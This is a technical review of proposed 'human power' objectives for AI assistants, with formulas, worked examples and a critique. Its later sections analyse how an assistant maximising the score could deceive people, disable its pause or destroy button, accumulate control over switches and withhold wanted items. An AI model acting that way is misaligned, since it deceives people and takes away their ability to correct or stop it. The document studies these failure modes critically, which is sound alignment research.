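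The joint objective gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues think there is no correct answer to whom an assistant should favour. Heitzig and Potham criticise the empowerment literature for lacking a way to combine several people's power, and their own objective includes one. Summing empowerments also requires the assistant to know which actions every bystander can take, which is difficult in a hospital corridor or a shared office.

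## Power as the probability of attaining goals under a model of the human, 2025 to 2026

Most researchers working on assistants so far have had the assistant raise a person's empowerment, or a substitute for it, and then checked separately whether the person got what they wanted. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead uses goal attainment as the measure of power. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Heitzig and Potham derived parts of the 2025 formula from loose arguments about what an assistant ought to prefer, then rebuilt the formula from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026).

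The calculation first finds the person's capability C for each candidate goal, then combines these capabilities into one number, the person's individual power P_ind. Both stages need a list of candidate goals and a goal-conditioned policy that predicts how the person would pursue each one.

### Capability for one goal

A candidate goal g is a set of states. The capability of a person in state s is defined as follows:

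- C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g.
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is outside g and nothing can happen after s.
- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] in every other state.

E is the average over the possible next states s′, assuming the person follows their policy for g, the assistant follows its actual policy, and any other people act as the model predicts, averaged over the goals they might have. The calculation starts with the final states and works backwards.

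Suppose a resident of the two-lamp room always presses the switch for the lamp they want, and gets one more try if the wrong lamp lights. With γ = 0.9, the capability before the second press is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Before the first press it is 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.81) ≈ 0.88. Without discounting, the capability before the first press would be 0.99, the probability that at least one of two presses works.

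The recursion stops when the person first attains the goal. In the 2025 version it kept running and added 1 for every visit to a goal state, so Heitzig and Potham had to require that no state in a goal could lead to another state in the same goal. Otherwise the total could have exceeded 1 and would not have been a probability.

A person's capability for a goal is the probability that they would attain it if they pursued it, and every candidate goal counts whether or not anyone holds it. An assistant therefore gains nothing by persuading someone to want something easier, as long as the person would still pursue each goal in the same way. Capability also does not depend on whether the person's own actions bring the goal about. The hotel guest whose heating always comes on has a capability of 1 for a warm room without touching anything.

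### Six axioms and a pragmatic choice

Heitzig and Potham support the recursion with six axioms, which in plain words are these:

1. Capability depends only on how probable each course of events is, given how everyone behaves.
2. It is zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal.
3. It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal and less than 1 otherwise, because a goal can lose its point while the person waits.
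4. Until the person attains the goal, it depends only on the capabilities they might have at the next step and the probability of each.
5. It changes continuously with those prospects, and better prospects always mean a higher capability.
6. If two states share a possible outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome with another one in both states does not change which state is better.

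The last axiom is the "independence" condition from the theory of rational choice under risk. With it, Heitzig and Potham can apply a classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which gives

C(s, g) = F(E[f(C(s′, g))])

for every state from which the person has not yet attained the goal but still might. F and f are continuous, strictly increasing functions, and the axioms do not say which ones.

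Many choices of f and F satisfy every condition, such as f(x) = x² and F(y) = γ√y. With these functions, a person with an even chance of attaining a goal at the next step would have a capability of 0.71γ instead of 0.5γ, and C would no longer be a probability. So the axioms do not establish that capability is a discounted probability. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest option, f(x) = x and F(y) = γy, and call the choice pragmatic. They considered stricter axioms but thought them hard to defend without assuming a theory of rational choice. Their choice is sensible, partly because the upper limit of 1 rules out a "utility monster", a person whose enormous utilities would outweigh everyone else's.

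Requiring any unattained goal to have a capability below 1 forces γ to be below 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement, since no discount is needed over a finite number of steps. They also extend capability to goals about the whole path, and discount by the number of steps until the path so far guarantees success. This puts avoidance goals at a disadvantage. Over ten steps with γ = 0.9, a person certain never to enter a forbidden room has a capability of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, because success is not guaranteed until the end, while a person certain to reach the next room in one step has a capability of 0.9. With γ = 1, both have a capability of 1.

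### From many capabilities to one number

The second stage turns the capabilities into individual power, and here seven further axioms determine the formula almost completely. They work in three steps.

If power satisfies four of the axioms, then by a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu it has the form F(Σ f(C)), again with unknown increasing functions. The first axiom is that the names of the goals must not matter. The second is that power must change continuously and rise whenever any capability rises. The third is that a goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which state gives more power. The fourth is that adding a goal the person cannot attain must leave power unchanged. The third axiom excludes formulas in which the importance of one goal depends on how attainable the others are. The fourth excludes averages such as POWER, which falls when an unattainable goal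 is added.

Heitzig and Potham want their measure of power to favour reliability. If the probability of attaining a less attainable goal falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and that of a more attainable goal rises from 0.6 to 0.7, power must rise. This reverses the Pigou–Dalton principle, which economists apply to income and which counts a transfer from a rich person to a poor one as an improvement. The reversed principle makes f strictly convex, so its slope keeps increasing.

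They also require that a delay not change which of two states gives more power if it multiplies every capability in both states by the same factor. Most convex functions fail this test. Take f(x) = x + x², and compare a person with capabilities of 0.9 and 0 to one with 0.5 and 0.5. The sums are 1.71 and 1.5, so the first person has more power. If a delay divides every capability by four, the sums become 0.276 and 0.281, and the order reverses. Only functions of the form x^ζ pass, apart from a constant factor. Logarithms and negative powers would also preserve the order, but they are undefined at zero, which is the capability of an unattainable goal. Convexity then requires the reliability exponent ζ to be greater than 1.

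**A logarithm.** The last axiom concerns two independent situations that a person faces side by side, where each combined goal consists of one goal from each. Power in the combined situation must equal the sum of the two powers. Suppose the resident has two separate two-lamp rooms and a capability of 0.9 for each lamp. There are four combined goals, each with a capability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At ζ = 1, they sum to 3.24, which is 1.8 × 1.8, the product of the sums for the two rooms. Only a logarithm turns such products into sums, so

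P_ind(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all candidate goals g.

The multiplication is exact only without discounting, a condition missing from the proof. With γ = 0.9, each lamp in a single room has a capability of 0.81. Lighting the right lamps in both rooms at once has a capability of 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, more than 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.66, because the discount for waiting applies only once. Additivity is approximate when γ is below 1, and the approximation improves as γ approaches 1.

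Taking a logarithm matters little when the measure is applied to one person, because it does not change which state gives them more power. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham gave a related reason for calling the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary": combining several people's power would involve a further transformation anyway.

A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so 2^(P_ind) can be read as the effective number of goals within reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give another interpretation, which is simplest at ζ = 1. They allow this exponent, although the reliability axiom excludes it. At ζ = 1, P_ind equals log₂ N plus log₂ of the average capability. Without discounting, the average capability is the probability that a person with a randomly chosen goal would succeed.

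### Predicting what the person would do

All of these numbers depend on predicting how a person would pursue goals they may never have. In the 2025 version's model, the person acts out of habit with probability ν, and habit includes social norms such as driving on the right. With probability 1 − ν, they make a Boltzmann choice based on the value Q(s, g, a) they expect from each action a, where β again sets how rational they are.

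In the two-lamp room, someone who wants lamp 1 and knows how the switches work expects switch 1 to succeed with probability 0.9 and switch 2 with probability 0.1. At β = 5 they press the right switch 98% of the time, and at β ≈ 1.06 only 70% of the time. Another person could also reach 70% by choosing perfectly two times in five and otherwise following a habit of pressing either switch with equal probability. Both β and ν can vary from state to state, which, as Heitzig and Potham point out, gives an assistant a reason to bring about states in which people choose better.

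The expected value Q depends on the person's beliefs about everyone else. Their beliefs about other people are a fixed part of the model and may be wrong. Towards the assistant, the modelled person is extremely cautious and expects the worst action that the assistant has not ruled out by a commitment:

Q(s, g, a_h) = E_others[min over a_r of E[U(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g)]].

Here U is 1 if the next state attains the goal and 0 otherwise, V is the value the person expects from then on, and the minimum is over the actions still open to the assistant.

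An example in the paper shows how much this rule matters. A person can press one of two buttons, and the assistant then carries out task A or task B. If the assistant has committed itself to doing A after button 1 and B after button 2, a perfectly rational person presses the right button for either task, so both capabilities are 1 and individual power is 1 bit. If the assistant has the same plan but has made no commitment, each button leads to the wrong task in the worst case. Both buttons then look worthless, and the modelled person presses one at random. Both capabilities fall to ½, and at ζ = 2 power falls to −1 bit. The worst-case assumption lowers the capabilities only by changing how the modelled person behaves, because they are calculated from what the assistant would actually do.

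A real person would probably try a button and see what happened. Heitzig and Potham say that the worst-case rule is "not for realism"; they chose it to give the assistant a reason to make commitments. The rule may suit an objective, but it is a drawback in a measurement, because we can learn little from the −1 bit in this example about what a person facing the two buttons could achieve.

The 2025 model has a computational advantage. The person's behaviour does not depend on the assistant's policy, so the assistant can calculate that behaviour before choosing its policy. But if the environment can return to an earlier state, the equations may have several solutions, some of them self-fulfilling. For example, a person who expects little from the better action seldom takes it, which makes the low expectation correct.

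In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham accept any goal-conditioned policy as the model of the human. The person still does not react to the assistant's hidden policy, but can adapt to the assistant's past actions, since the state can record them. Habit and Boltzmann choice remain as an example in an appendix, without the worst-case rule. Because any policy is allowed, researchers can use a model fitted to data about real people. But the axioms do not determine which model to choose, so two researchers who agree on everything else can assign the same person different amounts of power.

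### The two lamps

The values below apply to the original room, with a single press and no discounting. Someone who presses the intended switch 70% of the time succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

| Person and room | Capability, lamp 1 / lamp 2 | P_ind at ζ = 1 | P_ind at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses the intended switch | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Presses the intended switch 70% of the time | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
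| Guesses | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Trusts the labels after someone has swapped the wiring | 0.10 / 0.10 | −2.32 | −5.64 |
| Lamp 1 lights whatever the person presses | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a person who chooses perfectly, the calculation at ζ = 1 is log₂ (0.9 + 0.9) = log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85, and at ζ = 2 it is log₂ (0.81 + 0.81) = log₂ 1.62 ≈ 0.70. Empowerment is 0.53 bits in each of the first four rows.

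An assistant could help the person who gets the switch right 70% of the time in two ways. Repairing the wiring completely would raise both capabilities to 0.70 and power at ζ = 1 from 0.40 to 0.49 bits. Putting clear labels on the switches would raise both capabilities to 0.90 and power to 0.85 bits, if the labels eliminated the person's mistakes. The main practical attraction of including human error in a measure of power is that it captures gains like the one from the labels, which increase power far more than the repair without changing how the room physically behaves.

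The table can contain negative values because the example violates *coverage*, the 2026 version's requirement that every state belong to at least one candidate goal. Under coverage, the current state always attains some goal, so the sum is at least 1 and power is never negative. In the example, the dark room belongs to neither lamp goal. Adding the goal of a dark room, which the person has already attained, raises the perfect chooser's power to 1.49 bits at ζ = 1 and 1.39 at ζ = 2, and the 70% chooser's to 1.21 and 0.90. The perfect chooser still has more power, but the difference is only a little over half as large as before.

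The 2025 version had a weaker condition, that every possible trajectory attains at least one goal, and it allowed negative power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead require that the person has attained no goal at the start. Power then falls to minus infinity if every candidate goal is out of reach. Comparing scores from the three papers therefore requires checking which convention each paper follows.

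### Should the exponent be 2?

The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but do not fix its value. Smaller exponents favour having many goals moderately within reach, and larger ones favour having a few that are nearly certain. Heitzig and Potham prefer an exponent of 2, and their main argument is one of symmetry. It compares three situations in which exactly one of k outcomes will occur and each outcome is a goal:

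- The person can bring about whichever outcome they want. Power is log₂ k at any exponent.
- The same outcome occurs whatever the person does. Power is 0 at any exponent.
- Each outcome occurs with probability 1/k whatever the person does. Power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k.

A person who can choose any of k outcomes has all the power, while chance has all of it if the outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does. Heitzig and Potham suggest that these two cases should have values of equal size and opposite sign. This happens only at ζ = 2, where the values are log₂ k and −log₂ k.

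They also mention some formal conveniences of setting the exponent ζ to 2. If the person has no influence, P_ind is then the negative of the *collision entropy*, −log₂ Σ p², which measures how unlikely two independent draws are to give the same outcome. The version of empowerment that corresponds to P_ind also takes an especially simple form.

The symmetry argument does not fit well with the rest of the 2026 version, because it relies on negative values, which coverage excludes. If the person has two lamps, and the dark room counts as a third goal that is already attained, the three situations are worth 1.58, 1 and 0.58 bits at ζ = 2. These values are not symmetric, since the middle one is 0.58 bits below the highest and 0.42 bits above the lowest. The argument suits the 2025 version, which already contained a short form of it.

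A high exponent can also make measured power rise when a person who makes mistakes loses a choice. At ζ = 2, the person who presses the intended switch 70% of the time has −0.20 bits. If an assistant bypassed the switches and made lamp 1 light every time, the same person would have 0 bits, so an assistant maximizing only this number would take away the person's choice. With two equally attainable goals and ζ = 2, this happens whenever the capability is below about 0.71. At ζ = 1, keeping the choice gives this person 0.40 bits, compared with 0 for losing it. The preference reverses for this person at an exponent of about 1.67.

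This results from the preference for reliability, under which one certain goal can be worth more than two uncertain ones. Some such preference is reasonable, but a person who gets whichever lamp they want two times in three surely has more power over the lighting than one who always gets lamp 1. An exponent only slightly above 1 satisfies all the axioms and avoids most of the problem. At ζ = 1.1, removing the choice raises the score only if the capability is below 0.53, barely better than guessing. The main argument for an exponent of 2 is its mathematical elegance, which seems too weak a reason to accept this problem.

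### Near-duplicate goals

The measure requires a list of candidate goals, which Heitzig and Potham hope to draw from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, without using data about the individual. But such a list could easily contain many versions of one goal and only one of another, and the sum counts each version separately.

Suppose the list of goals for the two-lamp room contains five near-identical versions of "lamp 1 is lit" and one of "lamp 2 is lit". For a person who always presses the right switch, the sum at ζ = 2 rises from 1.62 to 6 × 0.81 = 4.86, and measured power rises from 0.70 to 2.28 bits, although nothing in the room has changed. An assistant could then raise the sum slightly, to 5, or 2.32 bits, by taking away the person's choice and making lamp 1 light every time. With one version of each goal, doing this would have reduced measured power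 from 0.70 bits to 0.

Heitzig and Potham recognise that uneven lists invite both honest error and manipulation, and that overly broad goals cause similar distortions. Their reply is an alternative definition that does away with a separate list and makes every possible state a goal. If there is only one path to each state, and the person pursues a distant state by heading for each state on the way to it, power can be calculated without listing the goals at all:

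2^P_ind(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ P(s′ | s)^ζ · 2^P_ind(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Here P(s′ | s) is the probability that the person reaches s′ when they try to, and the 1 is for the current state, which counts as attained. In the two-lamp room with γ = 1 and ζ = 2, a perfect chooser gets 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62, or 1.39 bits. If several paths lead to the same state, the goals are the possible continuations of the path instead of states.

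This definition prevents anyone from padding the list, but it makes the score depend on how finely the model describes the world. Adding details can change the score even if nobody cares about them. If the description of the two-lamp room also records whether the bulb flickers, which it does at random half the time, there are four possible outcomes instead of two. The person can attain each with probability 0.45, and their power falls from 1.39 to 0.86 bits. If the description instead records which hand the person used to press the switch, they can attain each of the four outcomes with probability 0.9, and their power rises to 2.08 bits.

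In 2025, Heitzig and Potham rejected goals that consist of single states, partly because they "would not behave well under world model refinements". The 2026 version offers such goals only as an option, but the objection still applies to them. Empowerment has much the same problem. If every state counts as a goal, the measure loses much of what a list of human goals adds to it.

Weighting the goals would deal with duplicates more directly, since five versions of a goal could each receive a weight of one fifth. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham consider weights that reflect how plausible each goal is. In the 2026 version, they suggest replacing the plain sum with an average over a probability distribution that the assistant could update as it learned about the person. Both proposals give up the axiom that the names of the goals must not matter. They also require someone to judge which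 goals are plausible, or which are really the same, and Heitzig and Potham had wanted to keep such questions of meaning to a minimum.

The problem is worse if the assistant can influence the list. Adding a goal with any chance of success always increases the sum, so an assistant that maximised the score could fill the list with easy goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that a system maximising capability can game the choice of its own goals. They announce a companion manuscript on the problem and an "architectural repair", but it does not appear to be public yet. Until a repair exists, the score is safe to use only with a list that the assistant cannot alter, and comparisons between people or situations need the same list.

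### False power

An error in the model of the person can distort the score even more than a bad list. Suppose someone has swapped the wiring, and the model assumes the resident knows this and will press the opposite switch. The calculated power is 0.85 bits at ζ = 1, but if the resident still trusts the labels, their real power is −2.32 bits. The assistant would have no reason to correct the labels, because in its model the resident makes no mistakes.

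The model may be more likely to overestimate what people can do than to underestimate it. Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the world model, or the choice of candidate goals, could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and so to wishful thinking, especially about human behaviour. If the assistant's training rewards a high score and also affects the model that produces the score, the score can rise because the assistant makes people more capable or because the model comes to overestimate them, which may well be easier.

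The model's predictions can also change the behaviour they describe. If an assistant predicts that a person will need help with a task and does it for them, the person never gets the practice that might have proved the prediction wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest that counterfactual questions could help, such as what would happen if nobody acted on the model's prediction. They do not work out how this would apply to the human model, and they call for independent teams to look for failures in the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose to refine the model through interaction and bound its remaining error. Their results hold for a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate.

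Even with an accurate model, an assistant could raise capabilities by deceiving people. Heitzig and Potham constructed an example with two fully rational people who each have one goal and must choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Their chances of attaining their goals are as follows:

| What the two people do | Capability of each |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 and 3/4 |
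| One defects, the other cooperates | 1 for the defector, 1/3 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1/6 and 1/6 |

Each person does best to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, so if both have correct beliefs about each other, one defects and the other cooperates. At ζ = 2, the defector then has 0 bits of power and the cooperator has −3.17. But if the assistant convinces each person that the other is going to defect, both cooperate, and each has −0.83 bits. An assistant that cares about the less powerful person would prefer this outcome and would lie to both people to bring it about.

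The score is correct here, since both people do have three chances in four. But it does not show that each has this chance because of a false belief and would choose differently if they knew the truth. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such an effect is undesirable, and remark that the better overall outcome might justify the manipulation. They also propose subtracting a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and how they actually behave. This would discourage both lies in the example. As described, however, the penalty covers only beliefs about other people, so an assistant could still mislead someone about itself or the rest of the world whenever that raised the probability of attaining enough of the candidate goals.

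## From individual power to an objective for an AI system, 2025 to 2026

Individual power is a score for one person at one moment. Most real decisions affect several people, now and later, with uncertain results, so an assistant needs a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power across people, then across time, then across the possible courses of events, to get a single number. The assistant's objective is to keep this number high.

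### Across people

The aggregate power of everyone in state s is

P_all(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−κ · P_ind(h, s)), summed over all people h,

where κ > 0 sets how much inequality counts (the papers write it as ξ). At κ = 1, a person with no bits of power contributes 1 to the sum, a person with one bit contributes ½ and a person with two bits ¼. A smaller sum means more aggregate power, so the least powerful people affect the score most.

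The argument for this formula resembles the one for individual power, with people in place of goals, and again leads to a sum of transformed values. A delay common to everyone subtracts the same number of bits from each person's power, and only a linear, growing exponential or shrinking exponential transformation keeps the states in the same order after this subtraction. Heitzig and Potham also require that a transfer of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one count as an improvement, which leaves only the shrinking exponential.

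Suppose κ = 1 and an assistant takes one option from a person who has 100. To make up for this, it would have to give at least two options to another person who has 100, or at least five to one who has 200.

Taking away someone's last choice is harder to justify. If two people have one bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and aggregate power is 0. If one of them drops to zero bits while the other rises to w bits, the sum becomes 1 + 2^(−w), which is greater than 1 for any finite w, so aggregate power falls however much the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham chose κ = 1 in 2025 for this reason and relate the result to minimal individual rights.

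The protection is much weaker when many people gain. At κ = 1, two others rising from one bit to anything above two outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. If a million others have one bit each, gains of about 1.5 millionths of a bit each are enough. In general, no gain to k others can offset the loss if k ≤ 2^κ − 1, so protecting one person's last bit against any gain to eight billion others would take a κ of about 33. The score would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person. At κ = 1 in a large population, the inequality aversion is rather mild, although Heitzig and Potham worry that it may look extreme.

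The formula also has the odd consequence that adding a person lowers the aggregate, because each person adds a term to the sum. One person with one bit gives an aggregate of 1, while two such people give 0. This does no harm while the set of people is fixed, but if births and deaths could change it, the assistant would have a reason to prefer fewer people. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings but do not address this one.

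### Across time and chance

Long-term power, L, looks ahead from the present state s_t:

L(s_t) = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) · 2^(−η · P_all(s_u)))^ρ], summed over u = t, t+1, …

Here γ_r is the assistant's discount factor, and E averages over possible futures. The parameter η sets how strongly the assistant avoids uneven power over time, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. The axioms for these two steps also permit a plain discounted sum and a plain average, and even formulas that favour unevenness and risk. Heitzig and Potham choose positive values for both parameters because they want the assistant to avoid sacrificing power at one time for power at another, and to reduce uncertainty. With η = 1 and no discounting, two time steps at one bit each give a sum of 1, while a time step at zero bits followed by one at two bits gives 1.25, which is worse.

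When ρ = 1, the formula can be calculated one step at a time:

−2^(−L(s)) = −2^(−η · P_all(s)) + γ_r · E[−2^(−L(s′))].

This is a standard discounted reward, in which the assistant receives −2^(−η · P_all(s)) at each step, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The 2025 version was this special case.

Because the reward is always negative, a future that ends early scores better than one that continues. If aggregate power is zero throughout and γ_r = 0.99, L is 0 for a single step, −0.99 for two steps and −6.6 for an endless future. Under one of the axioms, adding a final state in which everyone has unlimited power changes nothing, so the formula in effect scores the end of the world as if everyone had unlimited power. Anyone who applies the formula must therefore make final states repeat forever, as Heitzig and Potham do in their example of an assistant that someone can destroy.

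### Why the assistant maximises only softly

The assistant rates each action a by Q_r(s, a) = −log₂ E[2^(−L(s′))] and chooses it with probability proportional to 2^(β_r · Q_r(s, a)). At β_r = 5, an action rated one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely to be chosen. At β_r = ∞, the assistant always takes the highest-rated action.

According to the abstract for a seminar on Heitzig and Potham's work, an agent that fully maximised the score would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power. The model will contain errors, and the definition probably misses some aspects of power. Maximising the score fully might drive those missing aspects to very bad values.

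Soft maximisation has its own risk, because it gives every available action some probability. Suppose that at β_r = 5 the assistant can repeatedly choose an action that is three bits worse than the alternative. It does so about once in 33,000 choices, but over a thousand choices the risk adds up to 3%, which is high for an irreversible disaster. Heitzig and Potham recognised this problem and suggested that the assistant evaluate its options as if it would make many mistakes later, but act with a higher β_r. Soft maximisation also does little about systematic errors, because if the model overrates a harmful action, that action is still the most likely one.

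### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham worked out what an assistant with this objective would do in several small models. Some of their predictions depend on the objective accounting for human error, which empowerment does not.

**Menu size.** An assistant decides how many options k to offer, each of which attains a different goal. The person makes a Boltzmann choice with rationality β, so they pick the option they want with probability

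C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Individual power is log₂(k · C^ζ). More options mean more goals but also more mistakes, and the two effects balance at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). At β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options:

| Options | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
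| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

An assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant would avoid overwhelming people, but with 19 options the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time. A more careful person would do no better, because the assistant would offer them more options. At the optimum, the chance of success is close to 1 − 1/ζ for anyone reasonably rational, or one half when ζ = 2.

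An exponent of 4 would give about six options and an 80% chance of success. An exponent of 1.1, which worked better in the two-lamp room, would give about 191 options and a 10% chance. The exponent that best protects a fallible person's choice between two lamps therefore produces the worst menu, and no single value seems to work well in both cases. This may be partly because the Boltzmann model treats every added option as equally distracting, while real menus have headings and search boxes that help people find what they want.

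**Asking for confirmation.** A person wants the assistant to do either A or B, and gives the wrong command with probability ε each time. The assistant acts only after k matching commands in a row, and starts again if any of them disagree. With a discount factor of γ per command, the capability for each task is

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)).

The numerator is the discounted probability of getting every command right in one round, and the denominator accounts for rounds that must be repeated. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, C is 0.891 for one command, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. C is highest with two commands, so the assistant asks for one confirmation after the first command, which reduces the chance of doing the wrong task from 10% to about 1.2%.

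In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham did not discount the first round and got three commands. The values for two and three commands are so close that the exact number matters little. Both calculations also assume that the assistant's objective counts only present power. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant whose objective counts later power to ask more often, because the person keeps the choice while the assistant waits. This again requires that the state after the task still count toward the score, since otherwise finishing early improves the score.

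In the two-button example from the previous section, a commitment gave the person more power because the modelled person otherwise expected the worst. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham instead assumed a perfectly rational person who considers any action possible unless the assistant has ruled it out. They showed that if the person's goals do not concern the commitment itself, the person is never worse off when the assistant commits to a plan than when it follows the same plan without announcing it. The assistant acts the same way in both cases, but a person who knows the plan can respond to it better.

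They also claim that the best plan to commit to is the one that would be best without a commitment, but the two-button example contradicts this. If the person cannot tell what the buttons do, they press one at random. The assistant's best plan at ζ = 2 is then to ignore the buttons and always do task A, which gives the person 0 bits. Committing to that plan still gives 0 bits, while committing to do A after button 1 and B after button 2 gives 1 bit. The proof shows that the person responds best to a plan they know, but it does not compare the plans with each other. The assistant still has a reason to make commitments, though not necessarily the ones in the proposition.

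A complicated plan may be impossible to explain. If the assistant has only a few buttons to label, it could sort the candidate goals into one group per button and find a good plan for each group. It would then move each goal to the group whose plan serves it best, and repeat the planning and regrouping until the groups stop changing.

**Norms and resources.** Other predictions are less formal. An assistant would drive on the right where people expect others to, because collisions reduce power. It would divide money equally between two people if power grew in proportion to money or more slowly. But if power grows with the square of a person's share of the money, the score is highest at κ = 1 when one person gets everything, and at κ = 4 when both get the same amount. A moderate aversion to inequality is therefore not enough to prevent concentration of wealth when wealth makes further gains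 easier.

### The key and the locked door

Across their two papers, Heitzig and Potham report only one experiment with this objective, in the 2025 paper. In a small grid, a locked door separates a simulated person from a green square. The person cannot open the door, but an assistant can fetch a key and unlock it. The assistant does not know that the person wants the green square, and every open cell counts as a candidate goal.

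Heitzig and Potham used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state and corrects it a little after each step. Training had two phases:

1. The program learned how the person would pursue each goal if the assistant always did the worst thing it had not ruled out. To speed this up, the simulated person received extra reward for moving closer to the goal.
2. The program kept this model of the person fixed. It then learned the person's actual capabilities, and the assistant's policy, from the assistant's real behaviour.

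The experiment used ζ = 2, κ = 1 and η = 1.1, with a discount factor of 0.99 for both the person and the assistant. The value of β_r rose to 5 during training, so the assistant explored widely at first and less later. The assistant received no reward for the person reaching the green square.

In all five training runs, which differed only in their random seeds, the assistant picked up the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. Standing in the doorway would have left most of the grid out of reach.

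The experiment shows that a program can learn useful help from this objective in a very small world, but it provides little evidence about whether the objective is better than others. Heitzig and Potham did not compare their assistant with one that maximised empowerment, and the altruistic agent of Franzmeyer and colleagues had already learned to hold a door open without knowing the goal. Because every open cell was a goal, opening a door would improve almost any measure of options. The experiment included only one person, so it did not test aggregation across people. It also did not test the predictions about menus, confirmations or shutdown. Heitzig and Potham call it a proof of concept. They sketched a version with neural networks but were unsure whether its second phase would converge. In 2026 they announced a companion paper on larger environments and empirical validation.

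### Being paused and being destroyed

An assistant that helps people has a reason to keep running, so it is important to know whether this one would let anyone switch it off. In the model, the assistant has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. It can be restarted after being paused but not after being destroyed.

Suppose a person can attain 100 goals with the assistant's help and 90 without it. Each working button adds one more attainable goal, because the person can also decide whether to use it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) call these numbers bits but use them as counts of goals in their formulas. With κη = 1, the assistant's reward at each step is −1 divided by the number of attainable goals. The assistant expects the person to pause it in a fraction p of steps and to destroy it with probability q per step.

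Without working buttons, the reward is −1/100 at every step. With a working pause button, it is −1/101 while the assistant is active and −1/91 while it is paused. The pause button raises the average reward over time if p is below about 9%. The destroy button is harder to justify because its effect is permanent. At γ_r = 0.99 and p = 5%, the assistant leaves it working only if q is below about 0.09% per step, which amounts to roughly an 8% chance of destruction over 100 steps.

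Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant will usually accept being paused and prevent its own destruction. But it leaves the pause button enabled only if people seldom use it and do not depend much on the assistant. If the person could attain only 50 goals without help, the assistant would disable the button once it expected to be paused in more than about 1% of steps. As people rely more on such a system, it becomes less likely to let them stop it. An assistant that overestimates its own usefulness would resist being stopped for the same reason.

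The model also leaves out the main purpose of an off-switch, which is to stop an assistant that is doing damage without recognising it. The model assumes that the assistant always helps and that the person presses the buttons at random, so pausing the assistant never prevents harm.

### Deception and power of its own

The population objective rewards lying to the two people in the previous section's cooperation example. At κ = 1 and ζ = 2, deceiving each person about the other raises aggregate power from −3.32 to −1.83 bits.

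The assistant could also gain power itself. In an example by Heitzig and Potham, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and each switch controls part of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The assistant gives those switches to the person and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person does, although it has no reason to use that control. If each new box opened only after someone had flipped the leftover switches, the assistant would use them too.

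An assistant concerned with future power may also withhold things people want. Another example is a pill that would put the person who takes it into a permanent coma. For someone who can attain 100 goals, the assistant would hand over the pill only if the chance of their taking it were below about one in a million per step. The example is extreme because the pill offers nothing except the coma. A car or a ladder would make enough additional goals attainable to justify more risk. The assistant would refuse the pill even to someone who had thought carefully and wanted it, because it never considers what a person wants.

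Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deception, resistance to shutdown and a growing power gap between people and AI systems could result. They add that these effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. Here they assume that the score captures what matters about human power, although they argue for soft maximisation partly on the grounds that it does not. A count of attainable goals can miss what people lose when an assistant deceives them or when they can no longer switch it off.

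### Hedging and constraints

One of Heitzig and Potham's more concrete proposals is to include the assistant's possible failure in its world model. If the model includes a chance that the assistant will stop working, the assistant has a reason not to let people depend on it. It would also have a reason to leave people able to stop it if the model included a chance that it will become corrupted and start to minimise human power. The assistant in the original shutdown model has no such reason. Heitzig and Potham have not recalculated the button example with either change.

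The corruption hedge also needs a correction. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham reversed the sign of the assistant's reward in corrupted states and reversed the total again when looking ahead from an uncorrupted state, so the two reversals cancelled and people's losses still counted as losses. In 2026, they applied the reversals to the logarithms P_all and L, where they do not cancel. If aggregate power stays at zero forever and γ_r = 0.99, L is −6.6 bits, which the reversal turns into +6.6 bits. Under this form, unlike the 2025 one, the assistant would count its own corruption as an improvement even though nothing had changed for anyone else.

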